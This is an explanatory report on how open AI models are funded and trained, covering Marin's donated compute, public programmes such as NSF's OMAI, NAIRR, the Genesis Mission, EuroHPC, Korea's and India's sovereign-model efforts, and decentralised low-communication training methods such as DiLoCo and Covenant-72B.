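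Jeff Hammerbacher then offered to take Marin into Open Athena, the non-profit he runs as chief executive, which was founded in 2024 to bring frontier AI to universities. Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten in about a year, and Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. They can stay from one training run to the next, whereas engineers on loan to Sematech usually returned to their companies after two years.

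| Model | Active parameters | Approximate training operations | Donated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Google |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Google |
| 129B mixture of experts | 16 billion | 1 × 10^23 | Google |
| 67B "Snowball" | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Google |
| 535B mixture of experts | 23 billion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Nvidia, through the Huang Foundation |

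The 8B figure comes from the rule of six and 12.75 trillion training tokens. The 535B run used only a little over twice as many operations as the 32B run, so much of the progress between them came from better methods. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball, before further training, beat the 32B model on the tests Marin had used to launch that model, with about a tenth of the operations. Hall reports that the recipe for the 129B model was 3.6 times as fast on Google's chips as an earlier one. A gain like that is worth more than tripling a donor's gift. Ten engineers at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, and their improvements can be reused in every later run.

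### The Huang Foundation's gift

The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, donated the chips for the 535B model. CoreWeave, a cloud company, delivered them several weeks early. Marin had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips from 15 July 2026, started the run in August and announced the gift on 2 September.

Open Athena did not give a price for it. By the earlier calculation, renting H100s for a run of this size would cost about $5 million at the October price.

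GB200s are newer, and the start-up Arcee AI's costs suggest a higher value. Arcee spent roughly $20 million, about half of all the venture capital it had raised, to train an open-weight model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. At the same cost per chip-hour, 80 days on Marin's 768 chips would cost $18 million. That is probably too high, since Arcee's figure may cover more than the chips. The whole gift is worth more than the final run because it supports Marin's compute for a year.

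The timing of the gift affected the model's design. Larry Dial, who led the architecture work, explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that the team wanted the best model it could finish by December. It planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Each week the team asked whether another week of speeding up the software would produce a better model by the deadline than starting training immediately. It also stayed close to designs that had already trained smoothly, because a failed run could have left the team with nothing by December.

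The team also had to move its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's. The software had no mature way to split a mixture-of-experts model across Nvidia chips, so the engineers wrote their own code for this, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). The donation saved Marin the rent but added work for its engineers. Nvidia may benefit, since anyone can now use Marin's published code to train large models on Nvidia chips.

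Marin needs engineers as much as chips for the work after pretraining, because it chose to develop its methods in the open. Feuer says that little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public and that the open software for it is less mature than what frontier laboratories use. Well-funded start-ups buy private datasets and hire large teams to build their own tools.

### Forecasting the result before paying for it

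Marin published a forecast of the 535B model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, before it had finished training. The method relies on the regular way in which loss falls as compute increases. Developers commonly describe the pattern with an equation of this form:

loss = E + A ÷ C^b

C is the compute used, E is the lowest loss the method could reach with unlimited compute, and A and b are numbers that developers estimate from small runs. Suppose a small run has a loss of 2.4, E is 1.6 and b is 0.1. The loss is then 0.8 above E. A run with 300 times the compute multiplies this gap by 300^(−0.1), or about 0.57, so the forecast loss is about 2.05. If b is actually 0.09, the loss will be about 2.08. An error of 0.01 in b changes the forecast by a little over 1 percent.

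Marin trained four small models, with between 1.6 billion and 27.7 billion total parameters, using about 1 percent of the compute planned for the main run. That would be about $50,000, given the main run's estimated cost of $5 million. The tests revealed an instability, which the team corrected before the launch. For a modest price, such tests can give donors or consortium members a rough idea of what their money will buy, though a low loss doesn't guarantee that people will find the model useful.

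The method has a good record at Marin. Dial reports that the 129B model and Snowball both finished within 1 percent of their target losses, and Hall says an earlier set of models allowed predictions within 0.2 percent at 300 times the scale. Open Athena called the 535B forecast a lower bound on performance because the team meant to keep improving the model during the run. The team did change the data mix partway through. Those changes could explain a score better than the forecast, so the run is a weaker test of the equation than one with a fixed recipe.

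Pretraining finished on 5 November, 26 days before the target date of 1 December, after the model had processed all 18 trillion tokens. In early September, Hall had described the run as "almost boringly well" behaved and in line with predictions. The software recovered from hardware failures by itself, and the staff had not needed an on-call pager system. The early finish is evidence that the cluster and software were reliable, but the model's quality is judged by its score.

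### What contributors can ask for

Engineers have influence because they can leave. Catanzaro calls everyone at Nvidia a volunteer for this reason, which helps explain why he tried to attract teams to Nemotron instead of ordering them to join. Resigning can also draw attention to a dispute, though the engineer gives up any say in the laboratory's next training run. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about unchecked AI development, the debate over slowing it down intensified, according to the Los Angeles Times.

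Losing one person matters less as a project grows. Hall missed most of the preparations for the 535B run, first on holiday and then through illness, and the work hardly slowed. A year earlier, when he was Marin's only full-time employee, the work could not have continued so smoothly without him. Marin's public code and records should also make it easier for new staff to take over. Its engineers get unusually clear credit, which can help them find their next job. Hall's launch note names the people responsible for the training recipe, the data and other parts of the work, whereas large laboratories often credit the organisation or publish a very long list of authors.

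Donors have the most influence before they give. Open Athena did not announce any role for the Huang Foundation in choosing the data or deciding what to release, and the foundation cannot take back published weights. But it can decline to renew its support when the year ends, and Marin would then have to find another cluster. Marin now has software for both Google's and Nvidia's chips, and a scheduler that can send work to machines anywhere, so it can approach more than one donor.

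## How do governments pay part of the bill?

A project like Marin that can't count on its donors may turn to a government. Governments pay for AI models in four main ways. A grant gives a project money for its costs. An allocation gives it time on a public supercomputer, usually for free. A subsidy lowers the price of chips that the project rents from a commercial provider. Under a matching arrangement, companies add money, equipment or credits to what the government contributes.

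| Instrument | Who applies | Who selects | What the state may ask for | What limits a long training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Research teams, sometimes with a company | The funding agency, with expert reviewers | Open release, regular reports, work on public goals | A fixed sum, which may arrive long after the team planned the run |
| Supercomputer time | Researchers and, in some programmes, start-ups | The body that runs the machine, with expert reviewers | Published results, an account of the hours used | Other users, time limits on each job, an expiry date |
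| Subsidised commercial chips | Start-ups, universities, public bodies | A ministry or programme office | A model trained at home, often in national languages | The provider's capacity and the subsidy's end date |
| Matched contribution | Teams that bring a partner, or an agency that recruits one | The agency chooses the project and the company decides what to give | A minimum share from the company | Credits that work with only one provider |

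The first obstacle is that a typical grant is too small. In 2026 the Department of Energy, which runs the American national laboratories, offered AI grants of either $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months or $6 million to $15 million over three years. A team that spent $750,000 entirely on chips could rent about 274,000 H100-hours at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour. That is a sixth of the 1.7 million hours in the example run at the start, which was far below the frontier. The largest grant would buy about three such runs, with nothing left for salaries.

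### A long run on a shared machine

A public supercomputer may have enough chips for a large run, but hundreds of research groups also want to use it. Suppose a project needs 1,000 of a machine's 4,000 chips for 72 days. Administrators commonly stop each job after about a day to give others a turn. Before each stop, the project must save a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume training, and then it must rejoin the queue. If it waits six hours each time, the run takes 90 days.

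Administrators can reserve chips for the largest jobs, as Stanford does for "hero runs" on its Marlowe cluster, but they then have to justify the decision to everyone else who was waiting. Allocations also come as hours that expire on a set date, so a project that loses a month to a software fault may not be able to use all its hours in time. The amount of computing an hour provides also depends on the chip. The Nvidia A100, used in several public machines that opened around 2022, has about a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

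### What the $152 million for Ai2 has bought

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia agreed to fund fully open models for scientists, which the non-profit Ai2 will build. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the project, called OMAI, which also supports teams at four universities. NSF's share comes from a programme for research infrastructure that is too expensive for an ordinary grant but too small to be a national facility.

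Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* reports that Nvidia's share includes B300 systems and software as well as money. NSF gives one figure for the whole share, so the match could be worth less than that figure if Nvidia valued the equipment at list price. Even at face value, the $152 million has to last five years and is less than the cost of a single run of 10^26 operations, which would be about $190 million at the October H100 price.

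The cluster went into service on 7 May 2026, nine months after the award. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) credits the project with several models that were already out by then. The 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2, which interprets images and video, beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on key tests. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model, matched earlier models with much less training data. Ai2 must have done most of this work on other machines. Peddie reports that Ai2 expected its first major model about 18 months into the project, which would be early 2027.

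Ai2 has kept releasing models in the meantime. In November 2026, it published Olmicro, five small language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for researchers to study how abilities develop during training. Ai2 did not credit OMAI in the announcement.

Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 percent of a training effort, close to the shares Epoch AI found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If Ai2 spent the whole award this way, about $27 million would be left for final runs. Ai2 argues that publishing the exploratory work makes the money go further, because other groups can avoid repeating the same experiments. This is a good argument for public funding in particular, since a company that paid for those experiments would want to keep the results private. The benefit depends on how many people use the published work. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *Position*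 that in late January 2026, Olmo 3 7B had about 170,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, against 6 million for Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B. Download counts understate the value, though, because a developer can learn from Ai2's training records without running the model.

Peddie expects most of the award to go on compute, so Ai2 needs other money for much of its staff. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that Microsoft then hired him, Hanna Hajishirzi, who was one of OMAI's leaders, and two other senior people. Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation created under the instructions of the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, was moving from general annual funding to funding individual proposals. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was expected to favour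 applications of AI over new open models. Ai2's board chair had also questioned whether charitable money was well spent on trying to keep up with the largest developers.

Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, replied that a broad and experienced team would continue the work with NSF and Nvidia. The foundation said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that its own strategy was still under development. GeekWire reported that Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, stayed at Ai2. Hajishirzi kept her post at the University of Washington, a partner university. The project still has its cluster, but a five-year public award for chips is less useful if the private donor that pays the engineers changes its priorities in the first year.

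### Sharing machines among hundreds of projects

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to machines that other organisations own. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes it as a federation of federal supercomputers, company cloud credits, datasets and pretrained models. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners.

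In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR with a partner in Texas (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). The centre will manage the portal, coordinate the machines and train users. The award does not pay for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so NAIRR still relies on agencies and companies to supply computing time. MeriTalk reports that the programme has no permanent legal status and that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it. Granted therefore goes too far in treating the award as making NAIRR permanent.

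NAIRR is designed for many small projects and would struggle to support a frontier run as well. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. Divided equally, those hours would give 800 projects about 87,000 each, worth $238,000 at the October price, and a committee that used them all for one model would have to turn down the other 799 projects.

NSF is also putting $100 million into as many as ten regional hubs. Universities, states, charities and companies will pool the computing power, while NSF pays for coordination, training and teaching materials. NSF's money may help partners organise an agreement they could not have reached alone, but they have to raise most of the money for the chips themselves.

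### Does the $2.4 billion for Genesis train models?

The Genesis Mission is an American programme, led by the Department of Energy, to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put the federal commitment at over $5 billion and said more than 15 agencies would take part. Much of this money supports research that uses AI.

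The Energy Department received more than 5,000 applications for its grants, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, and chose 278 teams. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the teams represent 342 institutions and share $250 million. Applicants for the larger grants had to bring a private partner, and companies were the largest group among the winners.

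Companies also contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the Department of Energy set up in February 2026. By July its members were the national laboratories and 41 companies, non-profits and charities, and the department counted more than $800 million in commitments from the consortium's partners (Department of Energy, 2026). These included chip time, credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. On 8 October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits.

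| Company | Pledge, US$ millions |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,000 |
| AMD | 500 |
| OpenAI | 200 |
| Anthropic | 150 |
| Google | 150 |
| AMP | 100 |
| Emerald AI | 100 |
| Amazon Web Services | 50 |
| Armada | 50 |
| Crusoe | 50 |
| Micron | 50 |

None of the $2.4 billion that 11 companies pledged to the Genesis Mission is cash, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. The White House did not explain how the companies valued their pledges, how long they would take to deliver them, or which agencies would get what. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that federal science agencies and their research partners can submit proposals for a share of $50 million in Amazon cloud credits over three years, which Amazon will apply to their existing contracts. If Amazon charges its October list price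 for reserved H100s, $5.97 an hour, the credits will buy 8.4 million hours, which would cost $23 million at the transaction price.

At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for about a dozen training runs of 10^26 operations if it were all spent on chip time. But the money is pledged by 11 companies, some of the pledges are for software, and OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell the use of finished models. No company has announced that its pledge will go towards a new frontier model.

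Most of the value will probably go toward using existing models. FedScoop reports that researchers on the Genesis platform can pick a company's model through a gateway and start work without a separate purchase. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes software agents that run on American companies' frontier models. The department also does training when it adapts those models and builds specialised ones for particular sciences. It had already set aside part of a $320 million package for a group of teams that will build such models, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

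The programme's clearest case of training a new language model is Genesis-Science-1, which the department announced in July with the start-up Arcee AI. Arcee will secure the compute, prepare the data and train the model, while the national laboratories will supply scientific data, realistic tasks and experts to judge the results (Arcee AI, 2026). Arcee had already spent about half of its venture capital on an earlier model when it took on this work. Some of the credits pledged in October could still go to the project.

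The laboratories can offer material that a developer would find hard to buy, such as old simulation code, failed experiments and supercomputer logs. Training on these records could teach a model how to continue unfinished research. Other organisations can also apply to contribute, and the Department of Energy (2026) checks each offer for scientific value, legal rights, available experts and technical fit before choosing. Contributors receive early access for evaluation and credit in the technical report, which is a modest reward because anyone will be able to download the weights.

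In return, the department gets a model it can keep on its own machines for years and adapt without a supplier's permission. Arcee has promised the weights, a technical report and some of the practice environments. If it releases nothing more, the model will be open-weight but not fully open.

When Genesis began, PYMNTS argued that it made today's cloud companies and chipmakers the gatekeepers of federally backed scientific computing. The later pledges strengthen that criticism, because a laboratory that builds its work around donated credits may have to pay the same supplier when they run out. Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, sees the arrangement more favourably. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), he says that companies invest first and "then the revenue will flow", but that the effort is less about money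 than about building something together. A gateway with several companies' models makes it easier to switch, and an open model would give the laboratories a fallback, but they would still need chips to run the models.

### Europe spreads its hours, Switzerland concentrates them

The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through EuroHPC, which also allocates much of the computing time. Researchers apply in regular calls, and outside experts assess the larger requests. EuroHPC has chosen 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with staff and services for AI developers. When these opened to companies in 2025, a start-up could request up to 5,000 GPU-hours for a trial or 50,000 through a fast procedure. Larger requests needed a fuller justification. At the October H100 price, 50,000 hours are worth $137,000.

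The planned gigafactories would be much bigger. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four of them, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, and private investors would share the cost. One site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, even with chips no faster than the H100. But the investors will want to rent out much of that capacity, so a public project would still have to compete for it.

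OpenEuroLLM is the EU's largest project for building open multilingual models. It has 20 partner institutions and began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme. Tan and colleagues report that the project has received over 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers: Leonardo, LUMI, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. At the H100 price, those hours would be worth about $27 million, but some of the machines have slower chips. The machines are in four different countries, so a conventional final training run could use only the hours granted on one of them.

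The project has so far released many smaller models as baselines. Tan and colleagues call their quality unremarkable compared with model families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron. They value the project more as evidence that public institutions can maintain a shared resource and govern it together. One of them receives OpenEuroLLM funding, so they have some stake in that judgement.

Europe's public computing grants went to separate models for French, Swedish, Norwegian, Finnish, Italian and other languages. These served speakers whom the large developers had neglected, but no project received enough chip time for a frontier model. The rules for allocating compute encourage this result, because ten sound proposals for a million chip-hours each are easier to approve than one for ten million, and each country can point to something it received. The European Court of Auditors also found in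 2024 that the EU and its members had coordinated their AI investments poorly. Newer projects such as OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and Salamandra cover many languages in one model, which partly addresses both the scattered grants and the poor coordination.

Switzerland had fewer parties to satisfy. Its two federal technology institutes, in Zurich and Lausanne, trained the fully open model Apertus on Alps, the supercomputer at the national supercomputing centre in Lugano. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, training the larger one took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, more than twice as many as Marin's largest run. At the speed and price used earlier, this would cost $12 million in rented H100 time. Public institutions supplied both the machine and the research team, so the project did not need a chipmaker's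 gift to begin.

Costs continued after Apertus was trained, because someone has to run the model before most people can use it. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, uses compute donated from several countries to give the public free access to Apertus. Pooling compute this way is much easier than joint training, because each donor's machines can run the model on their own and a donor's departure only reduces capacity.

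### Elimination in South Korea, subsidised chips in India

South Korea holds a contest to build sovereign models, meaning models that a state or its institutions can run, change and govern without a foreign supplier's consent. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Each team that needed chips would start with about 500 advanced Nvidia chips. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months, drop the weakest and give the rest more chips.

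The first review, in January 2026, eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver's model processed images with part of Alibaba's Qwen, including its trained weights. The ministry ruled that Naver's model did not meet the requirement for independent development. Naver defended this as an engineering choice and said it had technology of its own. The ministry then opened an extra place, which went to the start-up Motif Technologies in February.

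A contest lets the state judge finished models instead of promises. The state can also stop paying a team that falls behind, which is difficult with a five-year grant. The drawback is that each team has to do its own exploratory work, as Nvidia's research groups did before they joined forces. The rule on independence adds to the cost because teams can't save compute by reusing free weights. A government that fears losing access to foreign technology may find this extra cost worthwhile. But nobody can recall published weights, so the main danger is depending on a foreign developer for the next version.

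The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, subsidises the rental of chips that private companies own. It recruits cloud providers, agrees prices with them and covers up to 40 percent of the rent for the users it approves. For an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour, a 40 percent subsidy would leave the user paying $1.64. The state avoids the risk of owning machines that go out of date, and it can spread the work among several providers. But users must pay the rest of the rent, and the state is left with no machines of its own when the programme ends.

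In April 2025 the mission picked the start-up Sarvam, now a member of the Nemotron Coalition, to build a model from scratch for Indian languages. It allotted the company 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, worth $49 million at the October 2026 price and enough for about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at the speed assumed earlier. Sarvam's single block of chips gave it more usable compute than OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners have on four machines. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

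### Is public money well spent on models?

Tan and colleagues argue that governments should help pay for adapting and running models as well as training them, because free weights alone reach few people. They expect critics to object that public technology projects are slow, attract too few skilled people and fall under the influence of the companies they deal with. They cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as counterexamples, and say that governments could redirect what they already spend on buying AI.

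Those examples show that public bodies can produce important technology. They are weaker evidence about pay, because AI researchers can now leave for companies with far more chips, as several did at Ai2. A closer example is LAION, a German non-profit that used public supercomputers to train models linking language with images or sound. Its audio model CLAP had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026. These models are much cheaper to train than a frontier language model, so LAION's success makes a stronger case for public funding of specialised models than for a public attempt to match OpenAI.

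Some critics would rather see governments regulate private developers than pay for models. Tan and colleagues respond that regulation can prevent harm but does not provide universities with computers. They also suggest that a public funder could make its money conditional on developers letting auditors test saved versions of a model on machines the developers do not control. A government that supplies the compute is in a strong position to demand this before training starts.

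Current AI, a non-profit that began at France's AI summit in early 2025, combines public and private money. The French government gave €100 million, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce also contributed. Commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026, when the organisation was just starting to spend, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, calls the backers funders rather than investors because they expect no financial return. Current AI wants to build a free public alternative to commercial AI and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, but it has commitments for less than a fifth of that so far. The target works out to $500 million a year, about what OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024.

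## Can scattered computers with different owners train one model?

OpenEuroLLM's computing time is spread over four countries, and a conventional training run can't combine it. Low-communication training partly solves this problem by letting separate groups of machines exchange updates rarely instead of at every step. Project Tapestry, a plan for several countries to train a model together, would use such methods, and several start-ups have already trained models this way over the internet.

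### Why ordinary training needs machines close together

Large training runs usually use many copies of the model. Each copy processes a different part of the batch and calculates how every weight should change. The copies then exchange and average these changes, called gradients, so that they all begin the next step with identical weights. No copy can continue until the exchange is finished.

In a data centre, chips in the same server can send each other hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers can send each other tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, hundreds of times slower than the links between servers. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671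 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years if copies of the model exchanged full gradients over typical home connections.

When every copy of the model has to wait for the others, a failure in one also delays the rest. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned the cluster and could restart from a checkpoint on spare machines. A project that borrows computers from strangers loses machines more often and can't make their owners bring them back.

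### Many local steps, then one exchange

Most low-communication training builds on a method from Google DeepMind, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for many steps, using an ordinary optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights.
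3. Each site subtracts its new weights from its starting weights and sends the difference to the others.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser applies the average to the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

For M sites, the exchange is:

average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

new weights = outer optimiser(starting weights, average change)

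Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites finish the round with 0.90 and 0.94. Plain averaging would give 0.92, a drop of 0.08. The outer optimiser also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, the new value might be 0.90. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging. With eight workers, their method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

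The saving is easy to see for a model with 72 billion parameters. At two bytes each, an update is 144 gigabytes. A 1-gigabit link carries 0.125 gigabytes per second, so:

144 ÷ 0.125 = 1,152 seconds, or about 19 minutes

If each training step takes 10 seconds, 500 steps take 5,000 seconds of computing. The time spent exchanging updates depends on the schedule.

| Schedule for 500 steps | Computing | Exchanging | Total, relative to computing alone |
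|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 5,000 s | 576,000 s | 116 times |
| One exchange at the end | 5,000 s | 1,152 s | 1.23 times |
| One exchange, compressed fourfold | 5,000 s | 288 s | 1.06 times |

The example counts the update only once per exchange, but a common way of averaging sends about twice that volume over each site's link. This would raise the overhead from 23 to 46 percent, or from 6 to 12 percent with compression. Each site must also hold the whole model. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's records, so 72 billion parameters need about 1.2 terabytes, the memory of fifteen H100s. Sites with slower chips delay the others unless they do fewer steps.

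A bigger omission is the loss of quality caused by the sites' weights drifting apart between exchanges. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. A project would then need 1.5 times as many operations to get an equally good model, which matters far more than a 6 percent delay. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as one.

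This loss can cancel the savings from using cheaper chips. Small blocks of chips may rent for less than large ones with fast networks, as Elon Musk suggested. But if training on eight small blocks takes 1.5 times the compute, those blocks must be at least a third cheaper per unit of compute to be worth using, which free or idle chips easily are.

### Sending less and waiting less

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduces the remaining delay by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times while training continues. According to Epoch AI, combining this with fewer bits per number cuts the bandwidth needed to about a hundredth of what ordinary training needs.

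SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes. In its biggest run, each site divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 changes from each block, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. The saving compared with sending every change at 32 bits is:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times

The site records what it leaves out of each update and adds most of it to the next one, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. An update for a 72-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 2 gigabytes.

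Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) deals with slow and broken machines. A central program waits for updates from a minimum number of sites, and a little longer if there is time to spare, then combines them, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average, some chip failed about every 13 seconds. A single group of machines that could drop failed machines and keep training spent 40 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 percent for 16 independent groups. The real experiments used thousands of chips and imposed the simulated failures on them.

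Pluralis Research, a start-up, splits the model itself, so a machine with little memory can take part. Each machine holds a few of the model's layers, processes some text and sends its results to a machine with the next layers. Those results are normally too large to send quickly enough over the internet. In Pluralis's 2026 run, a passage of 4,096 tokens would have produced 671 megabits at each handover. Pluralis designed the model so that these results take up about a hundredth of the space. The method should work better for larger models, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent but quadruples the computation, which leaves more time to send each result.

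### What the runs achieved

In 2024, Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, the first 10-billion-parameter language model trained across the globe. Nous Research followed with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. Both allowed only approved participants. Covenant AI and Pluralis later let anyone with suitable hardware apply without prior approval.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Machines taking part | Efficiency | Approximate operations |
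|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience, first run, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | — | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 sites, 16.9 on average | Computing 94.5% of the time | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 60 contributed machines at a time, plus 44 run by Pluralis | 63% of a central cluster's output for the same chip capacity | 3.1 × 10^22 |

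The efficiency figures measure different things. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each site computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Those times show how much of the run the chips spent computing, but not how fast they computed. The paper's batch sizes imply that 20 sites together performed about 8 × 10^16 operations per second, or 5 × 10^14 for each of their 160 Nvidia B200s. The figure assumed earlier for the slower H100 was 4 × 10^14.

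The 70-second figure also seems to require fast connections. Downloading 19 updates of 2 gigabytes each would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, the limit Lidin and colleagues give for each site. The sites probably had more bandwidth, perhaps a 500-megabit link for each of their eight chips. With a single link per site, the chips would have been computing only about two-thirds of the time.

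Covenant-72B's scores are close to those of older models trained in one place. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.1 percent. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scored 65.5 percent, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent, below K2's 82.9 and Llama 2's 84.3. After further training for conversation, it followed instructions better than K2's chat version but solved fewer school mathematics problems (63.9 percent against 79.0).

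These comparisons are weak evidence of how much the method reduces quality, because the models were trained on different data. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reports that the 72B model scored only 61.1 percent on MMLU after about 1 trillion tokens. The project finished pretraining on a small set of higher-quality data, including instructions, mathematics and code, which may explain much of the later gain. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B, which matched it in 2026, is well behind current models.

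The earlier runs produced weaker models. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, while the smaller Llama 2 7B, trained with somewhat more compute, scored 41.7. Consilience scored 24.2, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers, and trailed Llama 2 7B on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues used. Neither result shows how much of the gap came from distance between the machines and how much from data or other choices.

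Pluralis made a more careful comparison by training a second model with the same design, data and compressed communication on a reliable central cluster. The internet run's loss was slightly higher but followed the same course, and the run recovered without intervention after many contributors left at once. The central run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because both runs used compression, the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines and connections but does not measure the effect of compression.

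0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says that by July 2025 it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit connections. It publicised this in March 2026, when Covenant-72B was in the news, and said it had begun training the model again in public and would release the weights when it finished. The model has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but training it did not necessarily take more compute, because compute also depends on the number of tokens.

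Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because each machine can generate attempts at tasks on its own, even with slightly outdated weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way, with contributors who needed no approval to join. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part and that generating the attempts used four times as much compute as updating the weights. But Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

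### How far could this grow?

All these runs are small by the standards of the leading developers. At the H100 speed and October 2026 rental price used earlier, Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 operations would cost about $900,000. Pluralis-8B's would cost about $59,000. That run took 40 days and used 330 contributed machines, though only about 60 at a time. Marin's largest run used more than five times as many operations as Covenant-72B, on a single donated cluster.

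Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. Frontier runs were still about 1,000 times larger, but decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

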